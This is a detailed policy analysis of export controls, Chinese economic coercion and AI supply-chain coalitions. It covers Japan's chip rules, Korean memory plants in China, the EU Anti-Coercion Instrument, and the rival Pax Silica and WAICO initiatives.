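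But stockpiles run down, and by October officials and trading executives were warning that a yttrium shortage could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026).

Takaichi has still not retracted her remark. The furthest she has gone was to say in January that a Chinese-American conflict over the island would not by itself commit Japan to joining in. When she visited Shenzhen for a summit in November 2026, she and Xi shook hands but held no talks (The Jakarta Post's *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026)). China's restrictions on dual-use goods were still in force. Even a Chinese scholar interviewed in the state-run Global Times' *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (2026) said that months of earlier measures had not restrained Japan.

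There is no sign that Japan has loosened any chip control. On 14 February 2026, five weeks after the ban, it started requiring licences for equipment that contains certain reprogrammable chips. METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2025) shows that the cabinet approved this change on 11 November 2025, when the dispute was four days old, so it is weaker evidence of resolve than a rule approved after the ban would be. Still, the government could have postponed the rule in January and did not. Hamamoto, whose company sells export control software, had found no later change to the chip rules by early November 2026. Japan's trade ministry could have approved more licences for Chinese buyers, but the published rules would not show it.

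Beijing was demanding a retraction, so the dispute didn't test the chip controls directly. An earlier threat came closer to testing them. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that China might cut off minerals that carmakers need. Japan still extended its chip controls the following spring, but it has never imposed the servicing ban that Washington also wanted, so the threat may have had some effect.

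Japan and Australia fit Drezner's argument that governments resist an adversary because they expect to face it again. Takaichi would have had trouble retracting a statement about national survival without inviting further demands. Granting an export licence for a machine is a much smaller concession, and a government could do it unnoticed.

### Cha's proposal for joint retaliation

Australia and Japan each faced China largely alone. In *Collective Resilience* (2023), the political scientist Victor Cha proposed that countries China has coerced should promise to retaliate together whenever it coerces one of them. If Beijing believes the promise, they will not have to retaliate. Cha calculated that these countries sell China more than $46.6 billion a year of goods for which they supply over 70% of its imports.

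Cha's $46.6 billion is less than 2% of what China imports, but the value of trade is a poor measure of leverage. Rare earths are cheap too, and a shortage of them stopped car factories. The $46.6 billion might include something equally critical, or it might consist mainly of goods that Chinese buyers could do without for a year. Import shares don't show which, because they don't measure how soon Chinese factories would stop without each item. Some of the most damaging items to withhold would be chipmaking machines and materials, but the coalition has already banned the sale of several, so it can't use those as a new threat.

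China's treatment of iron ore supports Cha's idea, since Beijing spared the Australian product it most needed. But in September 2026 it began demanding cash deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of dichlorosilane from Japan, the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chipmakers use (ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026)). China gave unfair pricing as the reason. It was willing to make an important chemical more expensive for its own chipmakers, presumably to help Chinese producers replace the Japanese ones.

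The larger problem is whether members would keep the promise. In the earlier worked example, a new government with less fear of Chinese AI drops its control because staying costs 5 and is worth only 4.5. If a pact halved the probability of retaliation from 0.4 to 0.2, the cost of staying would fall to 4 and the government would keep the control. But it would also have to help the other members. If there are four of them, each with the same 0.2 chance of being the target, the government would have to help 0.8 times on average. It would then stay only if helping cost it less than 0.625 each time, an eighth of the cost of being the target itself.

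A pact costs its members very little if it deters China almost completely, but it can cost them more than it saves if it deters China only partly. Members can't know in advance which will happen. A government whose country sells a lot to China might also doubt that its voters would accept losing some of those sales because of a dispute over Lithuania, for example.

### The European instrument and the G7

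In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under Taiwan's name. China responded by blocking most Lithuanian exports and pressing European companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Taiwan set up a $200 million investment fund for Lithuania, and the United States offered export credits. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization but suspended it two years later. Lithuania got some help with its losses, but China faced few consequences for causing them.

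The episode helped persuade the EU to adopt the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which came into force in December 2023. The European Commission first examines whether a foreign government is using trade to force a policy change, which normally takes up to four months. The member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether they agree. This requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU then tries to negotiate. If that fails, the Commission can impose tariffs, restrict exports and investment, or exclude foreign companies from public contracts.

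The EU did not use the instrument in its first two years, although European leaders discussed using it when China announced its rare earth controls in October 2025. The procedure is slow for a dispute like the one over Nexperia. Its first two stages can take about six months, and China blocked the company's chips for five weeks. The instrument also has no fund to compensate firms for lost sales. It might help more in a dispute like Australia's, which lasted years.

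The EU also has trouble proving coercion. China described its duties on Australian barley as a remedy for unfair pricing, and it can present a delayed mineral licence as ordinary paperwork. Every member state has companies that would lose business if China retaliated against European tariffs, so governments will probably want very clear proof before they vote for tariffs. The targeted country may not want to escalate either, as with the Dutch, who wanted chips for carmakers and got them by negotiating.

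Supporters of the instrument can fairly argue that a deterrent should rarely need to be used, but it did not deter China's 2025 mineral controls. It may have had more effect on the United States. In January 2026, Trump threatened several countries with tariffs over Greenland, and some European leaders wanted to use the instrument in response. He withdrew the threat within days, though his reasons may have had little to do with the instrument. A government that might need protection from both China and the United States will be careful about joining a pact that one of them leads.

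The G7, a group of seven large democracies, asks less of its members. In 2023 it set up a platform for members to warn one another about economic coercion and coordinate responses, but they did not promise to retaliate or to compensate a victim. In June 2026 they pledged to rely on no single country for more than 60% of their rare earths by 2030. Japan already gets about 60% of its rare earths from China, so it could meet the target and still be unable to buy a particular one, such as dysprosium. Separate limits for each element would be more useful.

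A partner that needs quick relief mostly has to hope that the United States will bargain for it. Japanese officials asked for American help with the yttrium shortage in October, and before Trump and Xi met in November, Washington urged Beijing to send more rare earths to allies such as Japan (Business Today). China had already extended its suspension of the wider controls by two months under its truce with Washington. But it kept the restrictions on Japan (Hindustan Times, *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*).

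## South Korea, a partner with chip factories in China

South Korea sells chips to China and buys minerals from it. It also depends on China in a third way, because its two largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, own factories there. A firm that loses Chinese customers can look for others, and one that loses a Chinese supplier can use its stockpile while it finds another, but it cannot move a chip factory. The plants need Beijing's goodwill to operate and American permission to install new machines, so either government can damage them.

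### What the plants make and what they need

The plants make two kinds of memory chip: DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash, which stores data even when the power is off. According to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, Samsung's plant in Xi'an accounts for about 40% of the company's NAND output. SK Hynix makes roughly 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi and has about a fifth of its NAND capacity in Dalian, at a site it bought from Intel (Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025)). In 2023 the South China Morning Post's *Chip maker SK Hynix to complete plant construction* put Wuxi's output at about half of the company's DRAM and 15% of the world's.

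Both companies make the fast memory for AI processors mainly in South Korea, so the Chinese plants matter less to AI than these shares suggest. But AI data centres also need ordinary memory and storage, which are in short supply.

The plants use machines from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from their makers' engineers, and the plants also need newer machines every few years. NAND makers cut costs by stacking more layers of memory cells on each chip. A plant that cannot add layers will lose customers to cheaper rivals, even if its old machines still work.

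China could stop the plants' exports, as it did with Nexperia's chips from Dongguan. It has had good reason not to, because the plants employ many people and supply Chinese electronics makers. That protection may be weakening, because Beijing would lose less by closing a Korean plant as YMTC, China's main NAND maker, gains market share. The Straits Times cites estimates that YMTC had 38.5% of the Chinese market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% for all of 2025, while Samsung had slipped to 33.5% and SK Hynix to 17%.

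### From a one-year waiver to a yearly permit

The American controls of October 2022 would have stopped Korean plants in China from getting many of the machines they needed, but Washington gave them one-year waivers. The South China Morning Post reports that in April 2023, halfway through the waiver period, American officials asked Seoul to keep Korean chipmakers from replacing Micron's sales if China banned the company. Seoul had reason to agree because the waivers would lapse unless Washington renewed them, but after the ban it let its firms take the orders.

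Washington renewed the exemption anyway, on better terms. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, expanded the list of goods that the two companies' plants could receive as "validated end-users". Their suppliers no longer needed a licence for each shipment of the listed goods. The permission had no end date, so Seoul no longer had to win a new decision every year, and the companies could plan a new production line with some confidence that they could finish it.

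Washington could still withdraw the permission easily. On 29 August 2025, four days after President Lee Jae-myung's first visit to the White House, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that the permission would end on 31 December. The bureau would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not machines to expand them or upgrade their technology. It had no duty to consult anyone first, and its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) is only two pages long.

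The bureau argued that no American-owned plant in China had this privilege, which was a fair point about competition. But a month earlier, Seoul had promised $350 billion of investment in the United States as part of a deal to lower American tariffs. If Washington could take back an open-ended permission so soon after a large concession, Seoul had less reason to make concessions in return for another such permission.

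The bureau expected the change to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. It settled instead on yearly permits with quantity limits, and granted the first ones for 2026. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* notes that the companies must now find out every year whether Washington will renew the permits.

The risk of refusal can make an upgrade a bad investment even when each renewal is likely to succeed. In an invented example, an upgrade costs 3 and then earns 1 a year for five years. If permission is secure, the company earns 5. If it must renew the permission after each year, with an 80% chance of success each time, its expected earnings fall to about 3.4 (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41). At 70%, they are about 2.8, which is less than the upgrade cost. Washington could therefore discourage investment in the plants without refusing any applications.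 The example exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a plant that lost its permit would keep running for a while.

Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that the two companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. This is probably because the AI boom has raised memory prices enough that upgrades pay for themselves sooner.

These upgrades seem to conflict with the bureau's stated policy. According to The Straits Times, Samsung is converting the Xi'an plant from chips of about 200 layers to 286-layer chips, and aims to process 40,000 wafers of the new chips a month by December 2027. SK Hynix makes 192-layer chips in Dalian and reportedly has permission to make chips of up to 240 layers. Both companies say they are working closely with Washington, and Samsung says it is not adding capacity. It is unclear which licences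 they have received. American officials may be privately allowing more than their stated policy does. If so, they could withdraw that permission later.

The companies have begun to prepare for that. The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that both have quietly tested Chinese chipmaking tools, which cost 20–30% less than Western ones. If the tools work well enough, their plants in China will need fewer American permits, and Chinese toolmakers will gain two of the most demanding customers in the industry.

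### An empty room in Dalian

Washington also wants investment from the Korean companies, which gives them some bargaining power. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and says it needs higher earnings from Dalian to help pay for them. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was holding up the licences for the Dalian machines (The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026)).

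The two sides disagree about what counts as expansion. In 2023 SK Hynix built a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, in Dalian and has left it empty. The company now wants to install machines there and argues that filling an existing room adds no capacity. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, has refused to allow American tools for upgrades or expansion, although his department has not formally rejected the application. Kessler has the stronger argument about the word, because the cleanroom can't make chips until machines are installed.

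Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) adds that the company has worked with the department to rewrite its applications. The Treasury, which would also have to waive its restrictions on investment in China, is waiting for Commerce to decide. Solidigm is under time pressure because a federal tax credit for new chip plants expires at the end of the year. But it has not committed to New York and says it is considering sites around the world.

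At the same time, the companies are negotiating the 2027 permit to maintain the Dalian plant. American officials could make routine maintenance there depend on a decision about New York. There is no evidence that they have done this, but under the 2023 authorisation they would have had no maintenance permit to withhold.

James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues in an opinion article, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, that Washington is putting heavy costs on the companies whose investment it needs. China's state-run Global Times made a similar point when it urged Korean chipmakers to resist. Still, the American position has a security rationale. If relations broke down, China could seize the plants and their machines, so each upgrade adds to what it might control.

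### The missile defence dispute

South Korea has more reason than most countries to take Chinese retaliation seriously. In July 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight, for protection from North Korea. China objected mainly to the system's radar, which it said could see deep into Chinese territory and weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

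China never announced sanctions, but Korean pop concerts and television dramas disappeared from China. In early 2017, after the Korean conglomerate Lotte gave up a golf course for the missile site, Chinese inspectors closed most of its supermarkets in China, usually citing fire safety. Travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. Hyundai's car sales in China dropped sharply. The Hyundai Research Institute, a Korean think tank, estimated in May 2017 that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won that year, about 0.5% of its GDP.

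China left the chip plants alone and kept buying Korean memory. South Korea's exports to China rose by about 14% in 2017, largely because of chips. Beijing spared the goods it needed most, as with Australian iron ore, and punished firms that Chinese consumers could easily do without.

During the dispute, South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Park Geun-hye in March 2017 over a corruption scandal, and Moon Jae-in, who had questioned the THAAD decision, won the election in May. Two of the six planned launchers were already in place. Moon suspended deployment of the other four pending an environmental review, but he installed them in September after North Korea tested missiles that could reach the United States.

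Moon offered Beijing assurances instead. On 30 October 2017 his foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that South Korea was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American regional missile defence network, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. These assurances became known as the "three noes". On 31 October the two governments announced that they would repair relations. China eased its measures slowly and did not fully lift the ban on group tours until August 2023.

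Beijing thus failed to get the missiles removed but got a promise about what South Korea would not join later. That promise depended on who was in office, which suggests that assurances to a rival may last no longer than commitments to a coalition. When China invoked the promise in 2022, the conservative government of Yoon Suk-yeol replied that Moon had stated a position and made no binding agreement.

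### Caution over Chip 4

The THAAD dispute was still recent in 2022, when American officials proposed a chip supply group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The press called it "Chip 4", and some described it as an alliance against China. Korean officials avoided the word "alliance". In August 2022 Yoon's foreign minister, Park Jin, told his Chinese counterpart that South Korea did not intend to exclude any country.

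About 60% of South Korea's chip exports went to China and Hong Kong in 2021. Joining a formal group with Taiwan would also have irritated Beijing, whatever the group discussed. Korean companies worried that competitors in the other three countries might learn about their customers and inventories. Japan was also still restricting exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and continued to do so until 2023.

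South Korea joined but promised little. Officials from the four sides held a preliminary online meeting in September 2022. At a more senior meeting in February 2023, they discussed how to warn one another of supply disruptions. The group published no joint commitments and soon received little public attention.

The United States needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation to restrict chipmaking machines, but it could restrict South Korean memory chips under its own law. In December 2024 it restricted sales to China of the fast memory used with AI processors, and applied the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made in South Korea. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt from that month's new rule on chipmaking machines because of their own controls, but South Korea, which had not adopted comparable ones, was not. South Korea's caution spared it a public quarrel with Beijing, but its firms still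 had to follow American rules that their government had no part in writing.

### Camp David after its founders

South Korea made broader promises in another group, with the United States and Japan. On 18 August 2023 Joe Biden, Yoon and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, met at Camp David. They agreed to hold annual summits, and annual meetings of their foreign, defence and commerce ministers and their national security advisers. They also agreed to hold joint military exercises, share warnings of North Korean missile launches in real time, alert one another to supply chain disruptions, and cooperate on export controls. They pledged to consult one another in a crisis, but stated that this pledge created no legal obligations.

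All three leaders were politically weak at home or faced elections, and their officials wanted arrangements that could outlast those leaders. The missile warning system started working in December 2023. In November 2024 the governments set up a small secretariat, hosted by the South Korean foreign ministry and staffed by diplomats from all three countries. South Korea was to lead it for the first two years, followed by the United States and then Japan.

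The secretariat was barely two weeks old when Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Parliament impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. Kishida had resigned in October and Biden had left office in January, so by then none of the founders remained in office.

Much of the cooperation continued without them. The foreign ministers met in Munich in February 2025, in Brussels in April and in New York in September. The three countries' armed forces held the first two rounds of a joint exercise, Freedom Edge, in 2024 and a third in September 2025, when all three countries had new leaders. The missile warnings also continued.

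The yearly summit lapsed first. The three leaders met in Peru in November 2024 but held no three-way summit in 2025, although all of them attended Asia-Pacific meetings in South Korea that autumn. The commerce ministers, who would have to coordinate any export controls, first met in June 2024 and apparently did not meet in 2025. The three countries had also promised to coordinate development aid, but the Trump administration closed USAID in July 2025. The secretariat has no large programme to fund, since the governments lend it staff and keep the main budgets in their own ministries.

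This is some evidence that routine work is more likely than summits to continue after a change of leaders. Officers can plan an exercise and diplomats can schedule a meeting even if their leaders have little interest in either. The secretariat probably helped only modestly, because it was two months old when Donald Trump took office, and the ministers and armed forces already knew how to arrange their own meetings. North Korea's missiles also gave every new government a strong reason to continue. Missile warnings did not reduce South Korea's sales to China, so the fact that they continued is little evidence about whether export controls would last.

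### What Lee Jae-myung has kept

Lee won the election of June 2025 and kept more of Yoon's foreign policy than had seemed likely. His party's first motion to impeach Yoon had accused him of antagonising China and leaning too far towards Japan. As president, Lee visited Tokyo before Washington, kept the secretariat and the joint exercises, and left the THAAD battery in place. In Washington that August, he said South Korea could no longer simply rely on the United States for security and China for trade.

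Lee has also repaired relations with Beijing. South Korea began letting Chinese tour groups in without visas in September 2025, Xi Jinping visited the country that autumn for the first time in 11 years, and Lee went to Beijing in January 2026. When China began punishing Japan over Sanae Takaichi's remark about Taiwan, Lee declined to take sides. The kind of pact Victor Cha proposed would have required him to join in retaliating against China.

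During Lee's presidency, China has also punished a Korean company for working with the United States. In October 2025 it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of helping a US investigation into Chinese shipping. China suspended the sanctions a month later as part of its truce with Washington. South Korea kept its plan to invest $150 billion in American shipbuilding, but the truce came too soon to tell what Seoul would have done under longer pressure.

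Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China* describes a similar balance in 2026. Seoul joined the Pax Silica declaration and sent a vice foreign minister to its summit in June. In July it turned down China's invitation to send senior officials to an AI conference in Shanghai, but it helped eight Korean companies show their products there. Seoul is also working behind the scenes to get SK Hynix the machines for its Dalian factory.

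In November 2026 Washington tightened its rules on what Samsung may make for others by requiring an American licence whenever a Chinese company hires a foreign manufacturer to make advanced chips. Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The same article reports that the Commerce Department approved the export of those nearly 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though it is unclear how many were shipped. Lee's government could comply without adopting its own controls, but it would have had trouble persuading Korean voters that such sacrifices were necessary.

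The MATCH Act would affect South Korea differently from the Netherlands. Its exemption for existing foreign-owned plants should cover the Korean plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. But The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (2026) points out that the exemption mentions only exports and may not cover repairs, calibration or software updates. If it doesn't cover them, the Korean companies could buy a new ASML machine for Wuxi but might need American permission to have it repaired.

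The act could also help Samsung and SK Hynix keep their lead by delaying the expansion of their Chinese competitors YMTC and CXMT (China's main DRAM maker), according to 고 (2026) in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* adds that memory buyers have been counting on new Chinese supply to bring down soaring prices. The sales that the Korean companies lose to such a control (m) could therefore be negative, since they might earn more with it than without it.

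That gives Seoul a commercial reason to support tighter controls on Chinese chipmakers as long as its own plants stay exempt. As of November, Seoul had still taken no concrete steps on the three chip bills, while Dutch ministers were openly campaigning against the MATCH Act.

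## Pax Silica and the states that also deal with China

Pax Silica is the State Department's main programme for securing AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Most of its members also do a lot of business with China. After joining, South Korea continued to ask Washington to let SK Hynix equip its plant in Dalian, China, and this request did not conflict with its membership. One member has also joined a Chinese organisation for AI cooperation, and two others discussed AI with Chinese leaders less than a week after signing an American declaration on protecting technology.

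### Three texts and who signed them

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the summit in Washington but did not sign. The UAE, Qatar and India signed early in 2026, and ten more governments joined in a single week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian member that same month. The declaration had 25 signatories by August and 26 by November.

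The second text, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, attracted more governments because they could sign it without joining Pax Silica. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts 35 signatories by August. They agree to promote "pro-innovation regulation", to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and to help private companies invest across borders.

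On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a third text in San Francisco, the Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Britain was the only European signatory. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Kazakhstan did not sign. The signing took place at a "Founders Retreat", so Washington may not have invited every member, and a missing signature doesn't show that a government refused. Still, the absence of the Netherlands and Taiwan matters for chips, because ASML and TSMC are based there.

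The San Francisco text uses "super intelligence" where the earlier ones had "artificial intelligence". Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, traces the change to an executive order Donald Trump issued in September. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but American officials now use it for AI in general, including systems already on sale. A footnote says that for some participants the new term means artificial intelligence, so some partners evidently disliked it.

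### What the signatories promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* fits on two pages and contains no deadline, spending target or list of goods. Most of its verbs, such as "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek", describe attitudes. On technology controls, the signatories "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". The word "respective" leaves each government to enforce the rules it already has, so a member without chip controls has nothing to enforce. The text creates no body to check on members or settle disputes, and no procedure for expelling anyone.

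The rest of the text is aspirational. The signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and they intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. American officials hope the group will go further and lead to joint projects, export controls and less reliance on adversaries for minerals, chips and AI models, according to a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2026).

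The San Francisco text, which Tulsa Today reprints in full, is somewhat more specific. The ten governments agree that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a "shared endeavor". They define sensitive technology by what could happen if "hostile actors" acquired it, such as gaining a military advantage or undue economic leverage over the signatories. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and data networks. The text does not name China or any product.

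CoCom's members also worked without a treaty, but they had a list that included milling machines cutting along more than two axes. American and Japanese officials could both accept the San Francisco definition and still disagree about whether it covers a particular etching machine, and there is no committee to decide.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

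- pro-innovation policy
- uses of AI in important industries
- supply chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

WAM, the UAE's state news agency, still called the groups "proposed" three days after the signing. It reported in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) that officials had discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, so their first results should appear by about May 2027.

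### Safety, money and staff

Very little of this concerns the safety of AI models. None of the three texts mentions joint government testing of models, limits on dangerous capabilities, or reports of AI incidents. The December declaration calls trustworthy systems essential to security and prosperity but doesn't explain how to tell whether a system is trustworthy. The San Francisco definition covers technology whose misuse could threaten national security, which could include a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. The working group on security and resilience might take this up. At the retreat, a UAE official and the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, discussed end-to-end security for advanced models. Such security would make it harder to steal a model and run it without its developer's safeguards, but it would not show whether the model is dangerous in its developer's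 own hands.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* may make safety rules harder to pass. In the text published by Japan's foreign ministry, the signatories aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment", which MLex summarises as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The text is milder than that summary, since it also calls for "secure and trusted" AI. A government could probably require safety tests and still describe its rules as friendly to innovation, but a company that opposes such tests could quote the statement to any government that signed it.

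Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, openly describes its purpose as commercial and strategic. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that partners who align their policies could block China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, by keeping China from buying ports and major highways. Chip controls might still help safety indirectly if the group eventually makes chips easier to track, because governments would then know more about who can train large models. Members have not yet promised the controls this would require.

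Funding for Pax Silica is modest and partly hypothetical. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and it hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids to build a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, for up to $50 million. Applications closed eight days later, and the official listing gave the programme's total funding as zero, which may be a clerical error. A Senate committee has since asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica.

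For comparison, the IEA estimated that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost a little under $900 million a year. The fund is also meant for investment and would not compensate a member that China punished, so in the decision rule it adds a little to s and leaves p·r unchanged.

None of the Pax Silica texts sets up a secretariat, although the much smaller Camp David group has one. Pax Silica's staff numbers do not seem to be public. Helberg's office appears to do most of the organising, while members send their own diplomats.

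### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has chosen a more formal structure. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's foreign minister put the number of founders at 38 by 12 August, while The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* gives 37. No G7 or EU country has joined.

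WAICO is a treaty organisation open to every state, so it is not a minilateral coalition. The Russian foreign ministry has published the agreement, and *Интеллектуальное большинство*, by the Russian analyst Сытник, explains its terms. Each member has one vote in a council, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails. The organisation covers only civilian uses of AI. Its stated purposes include safety and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, but the agreement creates no permanent body of independent scientists and no binding way to settle disputes.

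China will probably have more influence than its single vote gives it. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the agreement sets no limit on how much of the budget one donor may provide. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised 30 of those countries a weather warning system. A government that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips in quantity anyway may value this help more than an invitation to discuss supply chain security.

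WAICO is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to a blog post relaying a foreign ministry briefing (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). Many other founders had not ratified it by September. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegates proposed the department at a first summit in Beijing.

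A country's membership in Pax Silica or WAICO does not reliably indicate its export controls. The Standard lists Malaysia as a WAICO member, but Malaysia promised in its 2025 trade agreement to align with American export controls, which is a firmer commitment than any in the Pax Silica texts.

### The letter about choosing sides

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter would tell them that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". A country that also joined the Chinese framework would lose its place in the American coalition.

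In *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Stanciuc (2026) sees the letter as an attempt to make up for a nonbinding framework. The Pax Silica Declaration has no rule against joining other groups, so the US was proposing to add a condition after governments had signed.

There is no public evidence that the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and the department would not comment on it. Сытник still described it as a draft after the BRICS summit of 12 September. Washington did not act on the threat either. In late October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still counted Kazakhstan among Pax Silica's 25 signatories and said it was the only one that also belonged to WAICO. After the San Francisco signing, The Standard described Kazakhstan as part of both groups. Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories there, but most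 other members weren't either.

Washington's main difficulty is that it wants Kazakhstan's minerals. The La Prensa opinion article *Pax Silica vs WAICO* argues that expelling Kazakhstan would defeat the group's purpose of reducing dependence on China, and that other governments will test an ultimatum that Washington can't enforce without harming its own interests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values membership in WAICO at 1 and in Pax Silica at 3. It will join both unless it thinks the chance of being expelled from Pax Silica for doing so is higher than one in three. If Washington would lose a supplier of critical minerals by expelling it, the government can reasonably guess that the chance is lower. The threat of expulsion would work better against a country with nothing that Washington needs, but such a country would also gain less from Pax Silica.

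The leak may still have had some effect. Drezner's work suggests looking for threats that succeed before anyone carries them out, and no second Pax Silica member is known to have joined WAICO since August. Singapore was considering an invitation in September and apparently still was in late October. China gave the number of founders as 38 in both August and November, though it may have stopped accepting founders. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the letter, because most Pax Silica members are American allies that had never shown much interest in the Chinese organisation.

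The letter also raised doubts about Washington. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer welcomed Pax Silica but asked why a government would bet on Trump's policies when they might not last. Giving up the option of dealing with China is hard to reverse, whereas a new American administration could drop the group within weeks. Washington therefore has to offer partners more than it would if they expected its promises to last.

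### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later for the founding of WAICO. The day after the founding, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood beside Xi Jinping for the group photograph at an AI conference there and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general. Tokayev told the conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

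Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres, but it makes neither advanced chips nor leading models. Both the American and Chinese sides have been willing to invest there. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that the Kazakh government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The two figures aren't comparable, since the first is the upper limit for a future project and the second is the investment received in one year.

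Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the newspaper that "everyone is hedging" and that her country was in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan is probably more at risk of being refused export licences than of losing its membership of Pax Silica. It needs American permission to fill a data centre with Nvidia chips, and Washington can withhold that without expelling it from the group. Recent American restrictions on Chinese companies that use data centres in other countries give officials a reason to look closely at a country with such good relations with Beijing.

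### Singapore and Australia visit Beijing

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, met Xi in Shenzhen on 20 November, five days after his government signed the San Francisco Declaration. The two countries began work on upgrading their free trade agreement to cover areas such as the digital economy and government procurement. China accounted for 11.7% of Singapore's goods trade in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Singapore, China launch FTA upgrade talks as leaders discuss closer AI ties*.

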